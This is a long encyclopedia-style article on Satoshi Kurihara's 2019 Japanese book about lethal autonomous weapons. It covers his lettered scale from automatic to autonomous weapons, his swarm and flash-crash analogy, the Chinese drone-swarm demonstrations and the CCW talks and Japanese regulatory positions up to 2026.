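# Satoshi Kurihara's "AI Weapons and the Future Society" (2019), a Japanese book on killer robots

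## The book, its author and the 2019 talks on autonomous weapons

*AI兵器と未来社会 キラーロボットの正体* (2019; "AI Weapons and the Future Society: The True Nature of Killer Robots") is a Japanese paperback about weapons that can attack without a human decision. Diplomats call them lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), and they are popularly known as "killer robots". Satoshi Kurihara (栗原聡), an artificial intelligence researcher at Keio University, wrote the book for general readers, and Asahi Shimbun Publications published it in September 2019. By then, governments had discussed such weapons for five years under a United Nations treaty and had agreed on some principles but no prohibition.

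### What kind of book it is

The book is number 731 in Asahi Shinsho, a series of small, cheap paperbacks (*shinsho*) that Japanese specialists and journalists write for the public. The National Diet Library, Japan's national library, lists it as a 189-page book for general readers, with a bibliography and a price of 750 yen. The e-book edition is dated 13 September 2019. Keio University's page *Kurihara, Satoshi* gives 192 pages, probably because publishers count the unnumbered leaves that librarians leave out.

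According to the publisher's summary, the book describes the present state of killer robots, traces the origins of intelligence and evolution, and discusses what science and technology ought to be. The summary opens with a warning that the day when AI can kill people is very near, and closes by recommending the book as a must-read about a society in which science-fiction films come true. This is sales copy, and Kurihara may or may not have chosen its alarming tone.

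Only one of the three tasks is about weapons, and the library's cataloguers seem to have read the book the same way. They classified it under 007.13, the number for artificial intelligence in the Japanese decimal classification, rather than under the separate numbers for military affairs or weapons engineering. Its three subject headings are "artificial intelligence", "science and society" and "military robots". None concerns disarmament or international law. The catalogue entry is weak evidence of how the book's 189 pages are divided, but it suggests a book about AI that uses weapons as a difficult test case, more than a study of arms control.

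No contents list, extract or review of the book has surfaced online, so readers have to look for its argument in Kurihara's other writing and talks: the slides of a November 2020 talk, *AI脅威論の正体と人とAIとの共生* ("The Truth about the AI Threat and the Coexistence of People and AI"), a March 2021 article of the same title that cites the book, and statements from 2025 and 2026. Kurihara (2025), *SFと現実の境界を越えるAIロボット* ("AI Robots Crossing the Border between Science Fiction and Reality"), is a set of slides that reuses his 2020 scheme of weapon types. These sources show what he thought within two years of publication and afterwards, but not whether a particular claim, example or proposal appears in the book.

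### Satoshi Kurihara

Kurihara, born in 1965, came to the subject as an engineer. According to Keio University's career list, he worked at the research laboratories of the telecommunications company NTT from 1992 to 2004, then taught at Osaka University until 2013 and at the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo until March 2018. He also directed the AI research centre at the latter. In April 2018, less than a year and a half before the book appeared, he became a professor in Keio's Faculty of Science and Technology.

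His 2000 doctorate from Keio University was about planning and learning for a machine that must choose its actions flexibly in complex, changing surroundings. Autonomous weapons raise a military version of that problem. Much of his later research concerns groups of machines or animals. His listed fields include swarm intelligence, in which abilities arise from many simple units acting together, and emergent systems, in which a group behaves in ways that nobody has written into any of its members. The keywords in *栗原 聡*, his entry in Japan's national research grant database, KAKEN, include self-organisation, autonomous agents and ant colony optimisation (ACO). In ACO, simulated ants mark the routes they try, later ants prefer the marked routes, and a good route emerges although no single ant has compared them all.

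Kurihara also studied real ants. In September 2018, a year before the book, he and colleagues published a study of how the Japanese carpenter ant tells nestmates from strangers by smell. They reconstructed one of the sensory hairs on the ant's antenna in three dimensions from 352 microscope sections. With other colleagues he had modelled how false rumours spread on Twitter by simulating users with different habits, and from August 2018 he took part in a government-funded project on AI control of traffic signals. This background makes it less surprising that a book on weapons contains a chapter's worth of biology and that the second task in the publisher's summary concerns intelligence and evolution.

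Keio University's department page on Satoshi Kurihara says he aims to develop general-purpose, autonomous AI that can live alongside people, which he considers critical for Japan because of its low birth rate and aging population. The 2020 slides also list autonomy among the functions an AI needs to really coexist with humans. Whatever warnings the book contains therefore come from someone trying to build the underlying technology for civilian use. This gives him technical authority on what autonomy involves, but also a professional interest in rules that restrict weapons and leave research alone.

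When the book came out in 2019, Kurihara was a well-connected senior researcher but not yet president of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI), the country's main scholarly body in the field. The president was Naohiko Uramoto, according to JSAI's list of past presidents. Kurihara had been a director of the society from 2009 to 2011 and editor-in-chief of its journal from 2014 to 2016, but his career list shows no JSAI office for 2019. That December he was also one of seven editors of a new edition of *AI事典*, an encyclopedia of AI with more than a hundred contributors. He wrote *AI Weapons and the Future Society* in his own name, and nothing in it commits the society. By JSAI's general meeting in June 2024 he was a vice-president; he left that post at the meeting and stood for election as a director. He became the society's 20th president on 28 June 2024 and has since been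 succeeded by Yoichi Motomura.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

Under the usual definition, a lethal autonomous weapons system (LAWS) is one that, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The definition covers any weapon that does this, regardless of what it looks like or how advanced its software is. The wording goes back to a November 2012 directive of the United States Department of Defense, and the International Committee of the Red Cross has used a very similar test.

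In the definition, "selects" means that the system itself decides which particular object to strike among everything its sensors detect. A homing missile steers itself, but it normally falls outside the definition because a person has chosen its target. "Attacks" excludes machines that only find and report targets. "Further" allows for a person who switched the system on, perhaps hours earlier and with only a general idea of what it would encounter. Michael Klare, in his 2018 review of Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*, used a looser phrase, asking what follows when machines can choose and destroy targets "without direct human guidance". The lack of direct guidance alone would also cover the homing missile, so the definition relies heavily on target selection.

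Remotely piloted drones are also not autonomous weapons, although they did a great deal to draw attention to the subject. The Japanese international lawyer Seigo Iwamoto noted in *致死性自律型ロボット (LARs) の国際法規制をめぐる新動向* (2014) ("New Developments in the International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Robots") that the number of American unmanned aircraft grew from fewer than 50 in 2000 to more than 6,000 in 2008. A human operator still picks the target and fires in an armed drone of that generation. People worried about what would happen once software took over those two steps.

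States have never agreed on this or any other definition in their formal talks. In April 2018 China circulated a paper that limited the term to weapons that, among other things, nobody can stop once they have started and that keep learning and extending their own abilities. Hardly any real weapon would meet that description, so a ban based on it would require states to give up little. The functional definition is much broader and may include some air-defence systems that armies already own. The publisher's summary of Kurihara's book follows the functional definition, describing killer robots as weapons able to attack without needing human judgement. Kurihara himself also distinguishes between automatic and autonomous machines within this class.

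### The talks in Geneva

The subject reached diplomats through human rights officials. Iwamoto starts the story in August 2010 with a report by Philip Alston, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. In November 2012 the campaign group Human Rights Watch published a report calling for a ban, and the same month the Pentagon issued its directive. In an April 2013 report, Alston's successor, Christof Heyns, asked states for moratoria on what he called lethal autonomous robots. The UN Human Rights Council took up the report in May, and the British parliament debated the matter in June. That November governments moved the question to a forum for weapons law, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW).

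The CCW is a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. Its main text contains mostly general and procedural rules. The restrictions are in separate protocols, each covering one kind of weapon, such as mines or incendiaries, and states can add new protocols. In 1995 they added one banning blinding laser weapons before any army had used them widely. Campaigners against killer robots like this precedent because they also want a ban before the weapons are in wide use.

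States held three informal meetings on LAWS, one each year from 2014 to 2016. In December 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to continue the work formally, and it first met in November 2017. The name is a little misleading, because any party to the treaty may take part and most speakers are diplomats. Military and technical advisers accompany them, and the Red Cross and campaign groups also attend.

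The group adopts its reports by consensus, as CCW meetings generally do, so a text passes only if no state objects. A treaty binds only the states that join it, and the states with the most advanced weapons would be slow to join a body in which others could outvote them on those weapons. Consensus keeps them in the talks, but it also lets any one government block a text, and the wording drifts towards what the most reluctant will accept. States that had lost patience with the CCW have twice written a stricter treaty elsewhere, on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and on cluster munitions in 2008. Several major military powers have joined neither.

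The GGE met in April and August 2018. Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed that it start negotiating a legally binding instrument. The United States, Russia, Israel, South Korea and Australia were among the countries that resisted, which was enough to block the proposal under the consensus rule. The group did agree on a report, dated October 2018, listing ten "possible guiding principles".

The group met again in March 2019 and on 20 and 21 August, for seven days in all. At the August session it adopted the principles, dropped the word "possible" and added an eleventh, on how people and machines should interact. In short form, and in the order of the 2019 list, they are:

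1. International humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, applies fully to all weapons systems, LAWS included.
2. Humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine.
3. Human-machine interaction, at whatever stage of a weapon's life it takes place, should ensure that the use of the weapon complies with international law. (This is the addition of 2019.)
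4. States must ensure accountability for developing and using such systems, which includes keeping them within a responsible chain of human command and control.
5. A state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use.
6. States should consider physical security, safeguards against hacking, and the risk that terrorists acquire the weapons or that they spread.
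7. Risk assessment and mitigation belong in the design, testing and deployment of these systems.
8. States should consider how the technology might help them to comply with humanitarian law.
9. Policy should not treat the technology as if it were human.
10. Policy should not hamper peaceful uses of autonomous technology, or access to them.
11. The CCW is an appropriate place to deal with the issue, as it seeks a balance between military necessity and humanitarian concerns.

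The eleven principles are not binding, and most of them restate duties that states already had. They do not include "meaningful human control", the phrase that campaigners wanted. The third comes closest, but it leaves the amount and timing of human involvement to depend on the circumstances and the weapon. A government could accept all eleven and still develop a system that selects its own targets. For an engineer like Kurihara, the ninth and tenth are perhaps the most interesting. The ninth is a warning against imagining that machines have intentions, which the phrase "killer robot" tends to encourage, and the tenth protects civilian research like his.

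The e-book went on sale about three weeks after the August session closed. If Kurihara discussed the talks in any detail, he most likely worked from the ten principles of 2018, since there was little time in late August to change a paperback due in early September. The treaty's members endorsed the eleven principles at their annual meeting in Geneva on 13–15 November 2019, two months after publication. They also told the group to continue through 2020 and 2021 and to work on a "normative and operational framework", a phrase that could cover a treaty, a political declaration or a collection of good practices.

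## How Kurihara explains autonomous weapons

The usual definition of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) depends on what a weapon does once switched on. Kurihara instead begins with machines in general and asks whose goal a machine serves and who works out how to reach it. He answers most fully in a 2021 article, using a washing machine, an insect and a robot vacuum cleaner as examples. That article cites the book only once, in a passage on banning LAWS.

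### Automatic and autonomous machines

The Japanese words for automatic, 自動 (*jidō*), and autonomous, 自律 (*jiritsu*), share their first character. Kurihara remarks that people speak of an automatic washing machine, but he has never heard of an autonomous one. He thinks it would be hard to tell the two apart from the outside. The makers of an automatic washing machine have the goal of clean clothes and build in only the behaviour that produces them, whereas an autonomous machine holds the goal itself and has to judge which action suits the situation.

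Military writers were already using the same terms, "automation" and "autonomy". *ロボット兵器の自律性に関する一考察* ("A Study of the Autonomy of Robot Weapons") (Ueno, 2019), published in the Japanese naval staff college's journal in July 2019, two months before the book came out, described robot weapons as moving from automation to autonomy as they merged with AI.

Living things are Kurihara's standard example of autonomy, but he thinks they have it in very different degrees. An insect's goal is to stay alive. When it detects something with its antennae or other senses, inborn rules determine which of its ready-made sequences of action it starts. Kurihara calls this a kind of autonomy very close to the automatic. People have the same goal but seldom think of it. They eat because they are hungry, and children do their homework to avoid a scolding. People stand out because they have far more behaviours to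 choose from, and because teaching and experience change how they react and add new behaviours. Kurihara concludes that a system deserves to be called autonomous if it can try out different behaviours and acquire new ones in pursuit of its goal. Animals that learn meet this standard. The Roomba vacuum cleaner and Sony's robot dog AIBO count as automatic machines, however wilful they look, and insects are also automatic, roughly speaking.

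Kurihara's account contains two tests, and the insect passes only the first. It has a goal of its own, which separates it from the washing machine, but it cannot add to its behaviour. (Real insects do learn a little, which may be why Kurihara says "roughly".) His final sorting depends mostly on learning. In his 2020 slides, too, an autonomous AI would look for the data it needs, learn from them, and combine past experience into new methods.

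### The scale from A to G

The 2020 slides also sort weapons into lettered types. Kurihara showed this scale again in 2025 and labelled it a classification as of 2019, the year the book came out, but he did not name the book as its source.

- Type A is a tool such as a pistol. A person pulls the trigger and handles the weapon directly throughout.
- Type B still needs a person to pull the trigger, but much of what follows is automatic. The Tomahawk cruise missile and homing missiles belong here. Kurihara puts air conditioners in the same class.
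- Type C follows a written program, and pulling the trigger is one of the program's steps. Kurihara calls it the "Roomba type". It works as its commanders expect, and it cannot deal with anything its programmers failed to foresee.
- Type C′ (C prime) has several preset goals, and its program picks one according to the situation. This "general-purpose Roomba type" varies its movements so skilfully that it seems to have a will. Kurihara considers it basically the same as type C.
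- Type D is a group of type C weapons working together. Each has fixed behaviour, but the group may do something nobody expected, which Kurihara thinks could be a fatal defect in a weapon.
- Type D′ is a group of type C′ weapons, with a greater chance of surprises.
- Type E receives a goal from people and decides for itself how to reach it. This is the "Terminator type", the autonomous weapon of the popular imagination. Commanders have an easy time with it.
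- Type F is a group of type E weapons.
- Type G receives only a very general goal, a "meta-goal", and generates its own goals from that. Kurihara includes it for reference, as a step towards superintelligence.

In an invented example, an army wants to stop a supply convoy. A type C drone flies to a set stretch of road, compares each vehicle with stored images, and fires at a match. If the convoy takes another road, the drone finds nothing. A type C′ drone might also carry a rule for attacking a radar station when it detects one. A type E drone is told only to stop the convoy. It could wait at a fuel depot, or it could destroy a bridge nobody had mentioned while civilians were crossing it. This freedom to choose its method makes type E both useful to a commander and hard to control. Kurihara accepts that autonomous machines will be harder to control than tools, and says in the 2021 article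 that they must never rewrite their own goals.

Kurihara's names for types C and E were not new. Paul Scharre's *Army of None*, which Klare reviewed in 2018, has a chapter called "The Terminator And The Roomba: What Is Autonomy?", according to the contents list at Barnes & Noble. There is no evidence that Kurihara took the pair from Scharre, since they are obvious choices for contrasting a frightening robot with a harmless one.

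Kurihara uses a single series of letters to sort weapons by several criteria. From B to C, control of the trigger passes from a person to a program, and nothing else has to change. From C to D, only the number of machines changes. From C to E, the machine starts to choose its own means. A later letter therefore does not necessarily mean a more dangerous weapon, and a large group of simple type C drones might be harder to predict than one type E drone.

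Kurihara's label for type C is also awkward: "autonomous weapon", with "automatic weapon" in brackets. Only the second name fits the test in his article, since he classes the Roomba as automatic. He probably uses "autonomous weapon" as diplomats do and puts his own term in brackets. *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons* (Conn, 2016) quotes the Pentagon's definition, which type C would meet.

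This double usage makes it unclear whether autonomous weapons exist. In the 2020 slides, Kurihara says that autonomous, general-purpose AI has not yet been achieved. In the article a few months later, he describes LAWS as weapons carrying autonomous AI and says that some have already reached a practical level. Both statements can be true only if the existing weapons are type C or close to it. In that case, they are not very new. Sexton and Carneal point out in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons 101* (2024) that lethal autonomous weapons are older than the computer.

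Kurihara is too confident that type C weapons work as their commanders expect, as his own article shows. Engineers now commonly train a program to recognise objects from thousands of labelled pictures instead of writing the rules by hand. Kurihara explains that the people who collect and label this data introduce biases that are very hard to remove, and that training can concentrate them. A type C drone with a trained recogniser could therefore follow its program exactly and still mistake a farm lorry for a missile launcher. He also observes that no engineer now understands every line of a computer's operating system, so people struggle to read and control complex software even when it is only a tool. He proposes using AI to monitor AI, but admits that this will leave people less and less room to intervene.

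### Why people see intention in machines

Kurihara writes that the Roomba type (C) looks like a machine killing people, and his note on the Terminator type (E) adds only that the machine seems to do it *on purpose*. He thinks a machine's appearance affects people more than what is inside it, and that this distorts the public argument about AI. Most people who watch a Roomba or an AIBO take it for a conscious machine that acts of its own accord, and then begin to imagine that it might hurt them.

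Kurihara's main example in the article is an NHK broadcast from the end of 2019, which used AI to present a new performance by Misora Hibari, a singer who had died in 1989. Many viewers disliked it, which Kurihara attributes to the "uncanny valley", the unease people feel at a figure that is almost but not quite human. He thought the singing voice was perfect and blamed the computer-generated body. He believes viewers would have accepted old film of the singer with the new voice. In the slides he adds that their biggest mistake was to treat the performance as the work of an autonomous AI, which does not yet exist. The book came out three months before the broadcast, so it cannot include this example.

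Language can have a similar effect. Kurihara wrote in May 2026 that people feel ChatGPT is creative because it quickly gives answers they had not thought of, although it only produces likely output based on its training.

A type C drone has no wish to kill either, and the people who programmed it and sent it out made the decisions that matter. But a weapon can be dangerous without having intentions, as a landmine is. Kurihara seems to recognize this, because his most detailed warning is about groups of simple programs with no goals of their own.

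### Programs that work correctly and fail together

In the 2021 article, Kurihara uses the flash crash to argue that tool-type AI is not necessarily safe, even though it does only what its makers have laid down. A flash crash is a sudden market fall produced by many trading programs reacting to one another. He writes that programs reportedly carry out more than half of all share trades. Each follows fixed instructions to buy or sell when certain conditions hold, and each may be free of errors. In his example, nearly all of them sell heavily if the price drops past a certain level in a short time. A few also monitor Twitter and sell if words such as "disaster" or "terrorism" suddenly appear in large numbers. When these few sell, the price falls, which triggers selling by the rest.

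Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten programs hold a company's shares, which stand at 1,000 yen, and that each program that sells pushes the price down by 10 yen. Two programs read the news, three sell once the price has fallen 2 per cent from its starting point, and five sell once it has fallen 5 per cent. A film studio then advertises a disaster film, and a burst of alarming posts follows.

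| Step | What sets off the sales | Programs selling | Price afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alarming posts | 2 | 980 yen |
| 2 | A fall of 2 per cent | 3 | 950 yen |
| 3 | A fall of 5 per cent | 5 | 900 yen |

The shares lose 10 per cent of their value although nothing has happened to the company and every program has worked as designed. If just one of the news-reading programs had sold, the price would have stopped at 990 yen, a fall of 1 per cent. An engineer who tested any of these programs alone would never have seen it move the price by more than 10 yen.

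Kurihara calls this a harmful case of emergence, which also helps ants find the shortest path and fireflies flash in unison. Emergence blurs his line between automatic and autonomous. He counts each ant as more or less automatic, but a colony that finds a route none of its ants knew has acquired a new behaviour. A type D swarm might likewise pass his test for autonomy as a group even if every drone in it failed.

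He then asks his readers to imagine that the programs control weapons. A real operation would use several machines whose programs would have to cooperate, so commanders could not relax even if the software in each machine were perfect. He explicitly applies this to automatic weapons whose trigger a person pulls. That would include groups of type B weapons, though his scale has no letter for such groups.

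Kurihara gives no worked military example, but a hypothetical one can have the same structure. Suppose each drone in a group fires at a vehicle if it detects a gun flash there, or if two neighbouring drones have already fired at it. The second rule is sensible, since the neighbours may have a better view. But if two drones mistake sunlight on a windscreen for a gun flash, the rest will fire too. If only one drone had made the mistake, the others would not have followed.

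### The 119 Chinese drones

Kurihara considers the use of swarm weapons in battle only a matter of time. As evidence, he cites a video of a demonstration by the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), which he says the company presented at an AI event in May 2018. In the video, 119 drones gather and scatter like a flock of birds, then divide into two formations and surround a target.

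The flight took place in 2017. CGTN's *China launches world-record swarm of 119 drones* (2017) appeared on 11 June of that year, and Feng (2017), in *Drone swarms vs conventional arms*, gives the same day for the demonstration. Kurihara's 2020 slides link to a page about Chinese drones whose address contains the date 12 June 2017. Ma (2018), in *中国固定翼无人机集群再创记录 200架协同飞行* ("Chinese Fixed-Wing Drone Swarm Sets Another Record with 200 Flying Together"), reports that CETC held the 2018 event on 14 May, but by then the company's record stood at 200 drones. CETC may have shown the older film again, or Kurihara may have merged two news stories.

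His description of the manoeuvres is better supported. The *People's Daily* article *当无人机有了"集群智能"* ("When Drones Have 'Swarm Intelligence'", 2017) lists grouping by target and encirclement among the 119 drones' manoeuvres. The drones were small fixed-wing aircraft, which are harder to coordinate than four-rotor drones because they cannot hover.

Kurihara contrasts this with American drone formations that, according to press reports, had already flown in Afghanistan and Iraq. He writes that those drones carried no AI and that a central computer steered them remotely. He judges the Chinese design better as a weapon because a formation that depends on headquarters is vulnerable to radio failure. The Chinese design also worries him more, since an unexpected group reaction would cause deaths and not just financial losses.

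This does not work as a contrast between the two countries, because both were experimenting with leaderless swarms. The Department of Defense (2017) had announced a test in which three fighter aircraft released 103 small Perdix drones over California in October 2016, eight months before the Chinese flight. The department quoted William Roper, who directed the office behind the test, as calling the drones "a collective organism, sharing one distributed brain" and saying the swarm had no leader. Elsa Kania, in China Brief's *Swarms at War* (2017), reports that CETC's 67-drone flight of November 2016 also used a network without a centre, and warns that the scarcity of information makes it difficult to compare the two countries. Kurihara compared an American system reportedly in use with a Chinese one still being tested.

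Viewers of the video could also make the error he warns about elsewhere. Drones that fly like a flock of birds look as if they are making decisions together, but viewers cannot tell from the video whether they are. Ma notes that consumer drones form shapes in the sky by following a preset program. CETC said its drones could control themselves and make decisions. This may well be true, but the flocking does not show it, and the evidence is the company's own claim.

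Kurihara's predictions about timing have mostly proved correct. The Wall Street Journal's *AI Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered Battlefield* (2025) reported the step he had expected. According to the machine-written summary in the OECD's *China Demonstrates Autonomous AI Drone Swarm for Military Operations* (2026), CETC has since shown Atlas, a system in which one operator controls up to 96 drones that coordinate reconnaissance, jamming and attack among themselves.

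### How far a swarm resembles a market

Kurihara grants that programmers could in theory prevent flash crashes by coding a response to anything the trading programs might do together. He says this is impossible in practice because the programs are too numerous, fast and complicated for anyone to predict the result, and because their owners keep them secret as intellectual property.

Secrecy is not a problem inside a single swarm, because one company writes all the software, knows every rule, and can fly the whole group before selling it. A trading firm cannot test its programs with its competitors' in this way. CETC did run such test flights, and the *People's Daily* reports that CETC's early aircraft sometimes lost control and fell into valleys and reservoirs, where the team retrieved them for their data. In 2018 CETC also announced a contest for swarms that had to fly from take-off to landing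 without human help or satellite positioning. The swarms had to pass through gates in random places and lost points for hitting decoys. Such a contest might well have revealed how sunlight on a windscreen affects the drones in the invented example.

Complexity is still a problem, because a large group of drones has too many possible combinations of actions to test. If each of 119 drones could only fire or hold its fire, the group would have 2¹¹⁹ combinations, or more than 10³⁵. Engineers usually test only the likely and the worst cases, but this works badly when a small change makes a large difference, as the second news reader did in the market.

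The comparison with the market is much closer when two hostile swarms meet. Each side then faces software that it did not write and cannot inspect, and each swarm reacts at machine speed to what the other does. Neither side can reproduce this in tests beforehand, because it does not have the enemy's drones. The market even has an advantage over the swarms, because an exchange can suspend trading and cancel some of the sales. Kurihara's analogy is most convincing in this case, but he does not make this argument in the 2021 article, which discusses only machines on the same side.

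It also explains why Kurihara did not exempt weapons that need a human's permission to fire. If all 96 drones of a system like Atlas sent requests to their one operator within the same minute, the operator would have about 0.6 seconds for each. If the drones were copying one another's mistake, their requests would seem to confirm one another.

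## Kurihara and other Japanese positions on regulation

Kurihara does not propose very broad rules, though his warning about swarms might seem to call for them because it applies even to weapons that a person fires. His 2021 article contains a strong moral judgement about autonomous weapons and almost nothing about law.

### Kurihara's view from 2019 to 2021

Kurihara calls war *gongo dōdan* (言語道断), roughly "unspeakable", and a machine ending a human life even more so. He regrets that several countries are developing such weapons, and notes that efforts towards a ban are under way at the UN. He thinks keeping machine killing from becoming a reality is a test of human wisdom. He cites the book for this last point without giving a page number, so the book presumably makes a similar point.

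This does not settle whether he supported a treaty ban. He wanted what a ban would aim to achieve, and he mentions the UN's efforts without criticising them. But he does not ask Japan or anyone else to sign a treaty, or say whether a rule should cover developing, owning or only using these weapons. His sentence is also consistent with preferring a voluntary code for engineers.

The end of the article is more about engineers than governments. Kurihara compares AI to nuclear power, where greater capability also brought greater harm, and expects human desire to push the technology forward regardless. He says that as someone who builds AI, he can only keep building it, but he feels a strong responsibility to consider the consequences and pay more attention to law and ethics. He suspects that the time when AI researchers could make whatever they liked is ending.

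Kurihara also had reasons to want research kept open. He considered autonomy essential to AI that lives alongside people. He also thought Japan was far behind the United States and China in machine learning but not yet in autonomy, where it could still gain a strong position. He regarded both technologies as worth having, and saw LAWS as a misuse of autonomous AI, just as fakes are a misuse of machine learning. This view is consistent with banning the weapons but not the technology.

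### The case for a binding ban

*Akahata*, the Japanese Communist Party's daily newspaper, took a more definite position. Its 30 April editorial, *Japan should move toward international ban on AI weapons* (2019), urged the government to work for a prohibition. It pointed out that nobody had settled who would be responsible if an AI-controlled weapon killed civilians or destroyed a hospital. Supporters said the weapons would reduce military casualties, but the editorial reported the counterargument that this would make wars easier to start and set off another arms race. About 30 countries were then demanding a binding prohibition.

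Kawaguchi (2016) summarised the legal argument in *今後の軍事科学技術の進展と軍備管理等に係る一考察* ("A Study of Future Progress in Military Technology and Arms Control"), published by the defence ministry's research institute. Under humanitarian law, an attacker must distinguish civilians from fighters, weigh the likely civilian harm against the military advantage, and take precautions. Human Rights Watch doubted in 2012 that a machine could make such judgements. It accepted that machines feel no fear or desire for revenge, but argued that they also lack the compassion that sometimes stops a soldier from shooting.

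Campaigners want to act early for practical reasons. A 2015 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American research organisation, warned that autonomous weapons would be cheaper and easier to build than nuclear weapons, and would reach black markets and terrorists. Stephen Goose of Human Rights Watch added that states would be hard to restrain once they had invested in such weapons. Kawaguchi shows that the campaigners' precedent, the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, was not purely preventive, since there had been incidents with lasers in the late 1980s and a laser weapon appeared at an arms fair in China in 1995.

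### The government's case for consensus

According to an editorial in *Akahata*, Foreign Minister Taro Kono said in March 2019 that AI-equipped arms "could be effective and efficient" for a country with a shrinking population. Kono also opposed developing unmanned weapons, probably meaning fully autonomous ones. The editorial ends by accusing the government of calling lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) effective and efficient, but the remark it quotes is about AI-equipped arms in general. Software that sorts radar images or steers a supply lorry could help a smaller army without selecting human targets.

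In May 2024 the government set out its position more fully, telling the UN that it had no intention of developing lethal weapons that operate without any human involvement, and that nobody could transfer responsibility to a machine. It wanted "effective rules" rather than legally binding provisions, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) ("No Agreement to Start Negotiating Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons; Drafting to Continue until 2028").

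The best argument for this position is that if Russia, China and North Korea stayed out of a binding protocol, Japan would give up weapons that its neighbours could keep. A weaker text that they all accepted might restrain them a little, although a government that dislikes a binding rule may also give little weight to a voluntary one.

### Layered rules

Kawaguchi recommends combining several kinds of rules, agreed among governments, companies and research institutes. One is legal review, in which a state's own lawyers check whether a new weapon can comply with humanitarian law. The United States, Sweden, Britain, Australia and Belgium were already doing this in 2016, each in its own way. Kawaguchi wants common standards and some international examination of new weapons. Reviews can start without a new treaty, but a government that reviews its own weapons has an interest in approving them.

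Kawaguchi also discusses three proposals by the arms control specialist Heigo Sato. States could control exports of the component technologies. They could ban the most dangerous technologies and keep the weapons out of whole regions, as nuclear-weapon-free zones do. Or they could freeze development and place the technology under international control until they decided what to do with it. The three proposals would affect a laboratory like Kurihara's very differently.

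### Do such weapons exist?

Kawaguchi wrote in December 2016 that LAWS did not exist. In March 2021 Kurihara wrote that some had already reached a practical level. Technology had advanced in between, but the two men probably also meant different things by the term. Kawaguchi reserves it for machines with "high autonomy", which can carry out the whole human sequence of perceiving, remembering, reasoning, deciding and acting. A drone that matched a vehicle to a stored picture and fired would not qualify.

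Kurihara's own society held a public session on AI and security in June 2018 (JSAI, 2018). Kentaro Minami of the foreign ministry said that people generally regarded LAWS as weapons that did not yet exist. Diplomats had set aside the question of how to define them because it would have taken too much time. At the same session, Sato described automated defences already in service, such as Israel's Iron Dome, which detects and intercepts incoming attacks, but nobody had decided whether these counted as LAWS.

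Kurihara names no weapon and gives no source for his claim, but under the functional definition he was right, and there is now little doubt about it. Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP, states that countries are already developing and using weapons that can select and attack targets without human intervention.

*Akahata* complained in 2019 that the United States, Russia and others called a ban premature because the weapons did not yet exist. Those countries can no longer use that argument, but campaigners have also lost the chance to ban the weapons before anyone has them.

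### Which weapons a rule would cover

On 4 September 2026, the GGE adopted by consensus a report containing a working description of LAWS. The description covers combinations of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and attack a target without an operator's intervention. It excludes cases in which the people planning or carrying out the attack choose the specific target and the time.

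According to the United Nations transcript, the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, explained the wording on the last day. A particular formation that the attackers have picked out counts as a specific target, but a category of targets does not if the machine decides which members to attack. So a commander who sends a drone against five lorries parked at a named crossroads has chosen the target, while one who sends it against any military lorry on that road has left the choice to the drone. The chair said that what matters is "what a system is capable of doing"; the group had considered but not adopted definitions based on a weapon's purpose or main function.

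The GGE's description divides Kurihara's lettered types at a different point than his own test does. His test is whether a machine has a goal and can try out or learn ways of reaching it.

| Weapon | GGE description of 2026 | Kurihara's test |
|---|---|---|
| B: a missile fired at a chosen target | Not covered | Automatic |
| C and C′: a drone that searches for vehicles matching stored images | Covered | Automatic |
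| D: a group of such drones | Covered | Each drone automatic, the group arguably autonomous |
| E: a drone told only to stop a convoy | Covered if it can attack without approval | Autonomous |
| F: a group of type E drones | Covered on the same condition | Autonomous |

A type C drone that flies to one building chosen by its commander and attacks at a set time would fall outside the GGE's description, while air defences like Iron Dome might fall within it. In a draft from December 2025, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), using a weapon only to destroy objects did not exclude it from the description.

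Kurihara offers his test as an explanation of autonomy, not as a legal definition. If diplomats used it as one, a ban would cover types E and F but not the simpler weapons that armies are most likely to have. China's 2018 proposal, which also covered only weapons that can learn, had the same weakness.

Kurihara's two objections to the weapons also lead to different rules. If the wrong is that a machine ends a human life, the objection applies most clearly to type E, because he holds that an automatic machine's goals belong to its makers. His warning about groups applies to type D, and even to several type B weapons working together, which the GGE's description leaves out.

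A proposal by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) comes closer to Kurihara's concerns than either definition. The ICRC (2026) wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly and those whose behaviour their users cannot predict. Unpredictability is the danger Kurihara sees in swarms. The prohibition on unpredictable weapons had wide support in the GGE but is not in the final text, according to 日本時事新聞, which cites the ICRC's working paper.

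### Restricting weapons without restricting research

Kawaguchi looked to chemical weapons for a model. Industry needs many of the chemicals that can go into a weapon, so the Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits them according to purpose. Inspectors also use thresholds for quantity and concentration, since a factory and a weapons programme need different amounts. Software has no comparable measure. Kawaguchi notes that one cannot tell from the components of an autonomous weapon how deadly the finished weapon will be, and Sato told the JSAI session that military data processing is much like commercial data processing.

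Much therefore depends on what the rule restricts. Export controls on swarm software could easily restrict a university project on traffic signals, and a freeze on the underlying technology would stop the work Kurihara considers most promising for Japan. Rules on using weapons would hardly affect either. The GGE's text consists mostly of such rules. It calls for measures that a company making care robots could ignore: limits on the types of target and on how long and over what area a weapon operates, a way to switch it off where feasible, and precautions against biased data and excessive trust in the machine.

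But rules on use do not stop the technology from spreading, and they are difficult to check. A software update could make a drone stop waiting for permission to attack, and an inspector looking at the outside would see no difference. Inspectors would have to examine the code, and governments are unlikely to let them. When the GGE was finishing its text, Türkiye put on record that nothing in it should limit legitimate research or require states to share source code or training data. Kurihara wanted open research and no killing by machines. Rules on use would probably allow the research, but they would give him little assurance that machines would not kill.

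### The UN talks from 2020 to 2026

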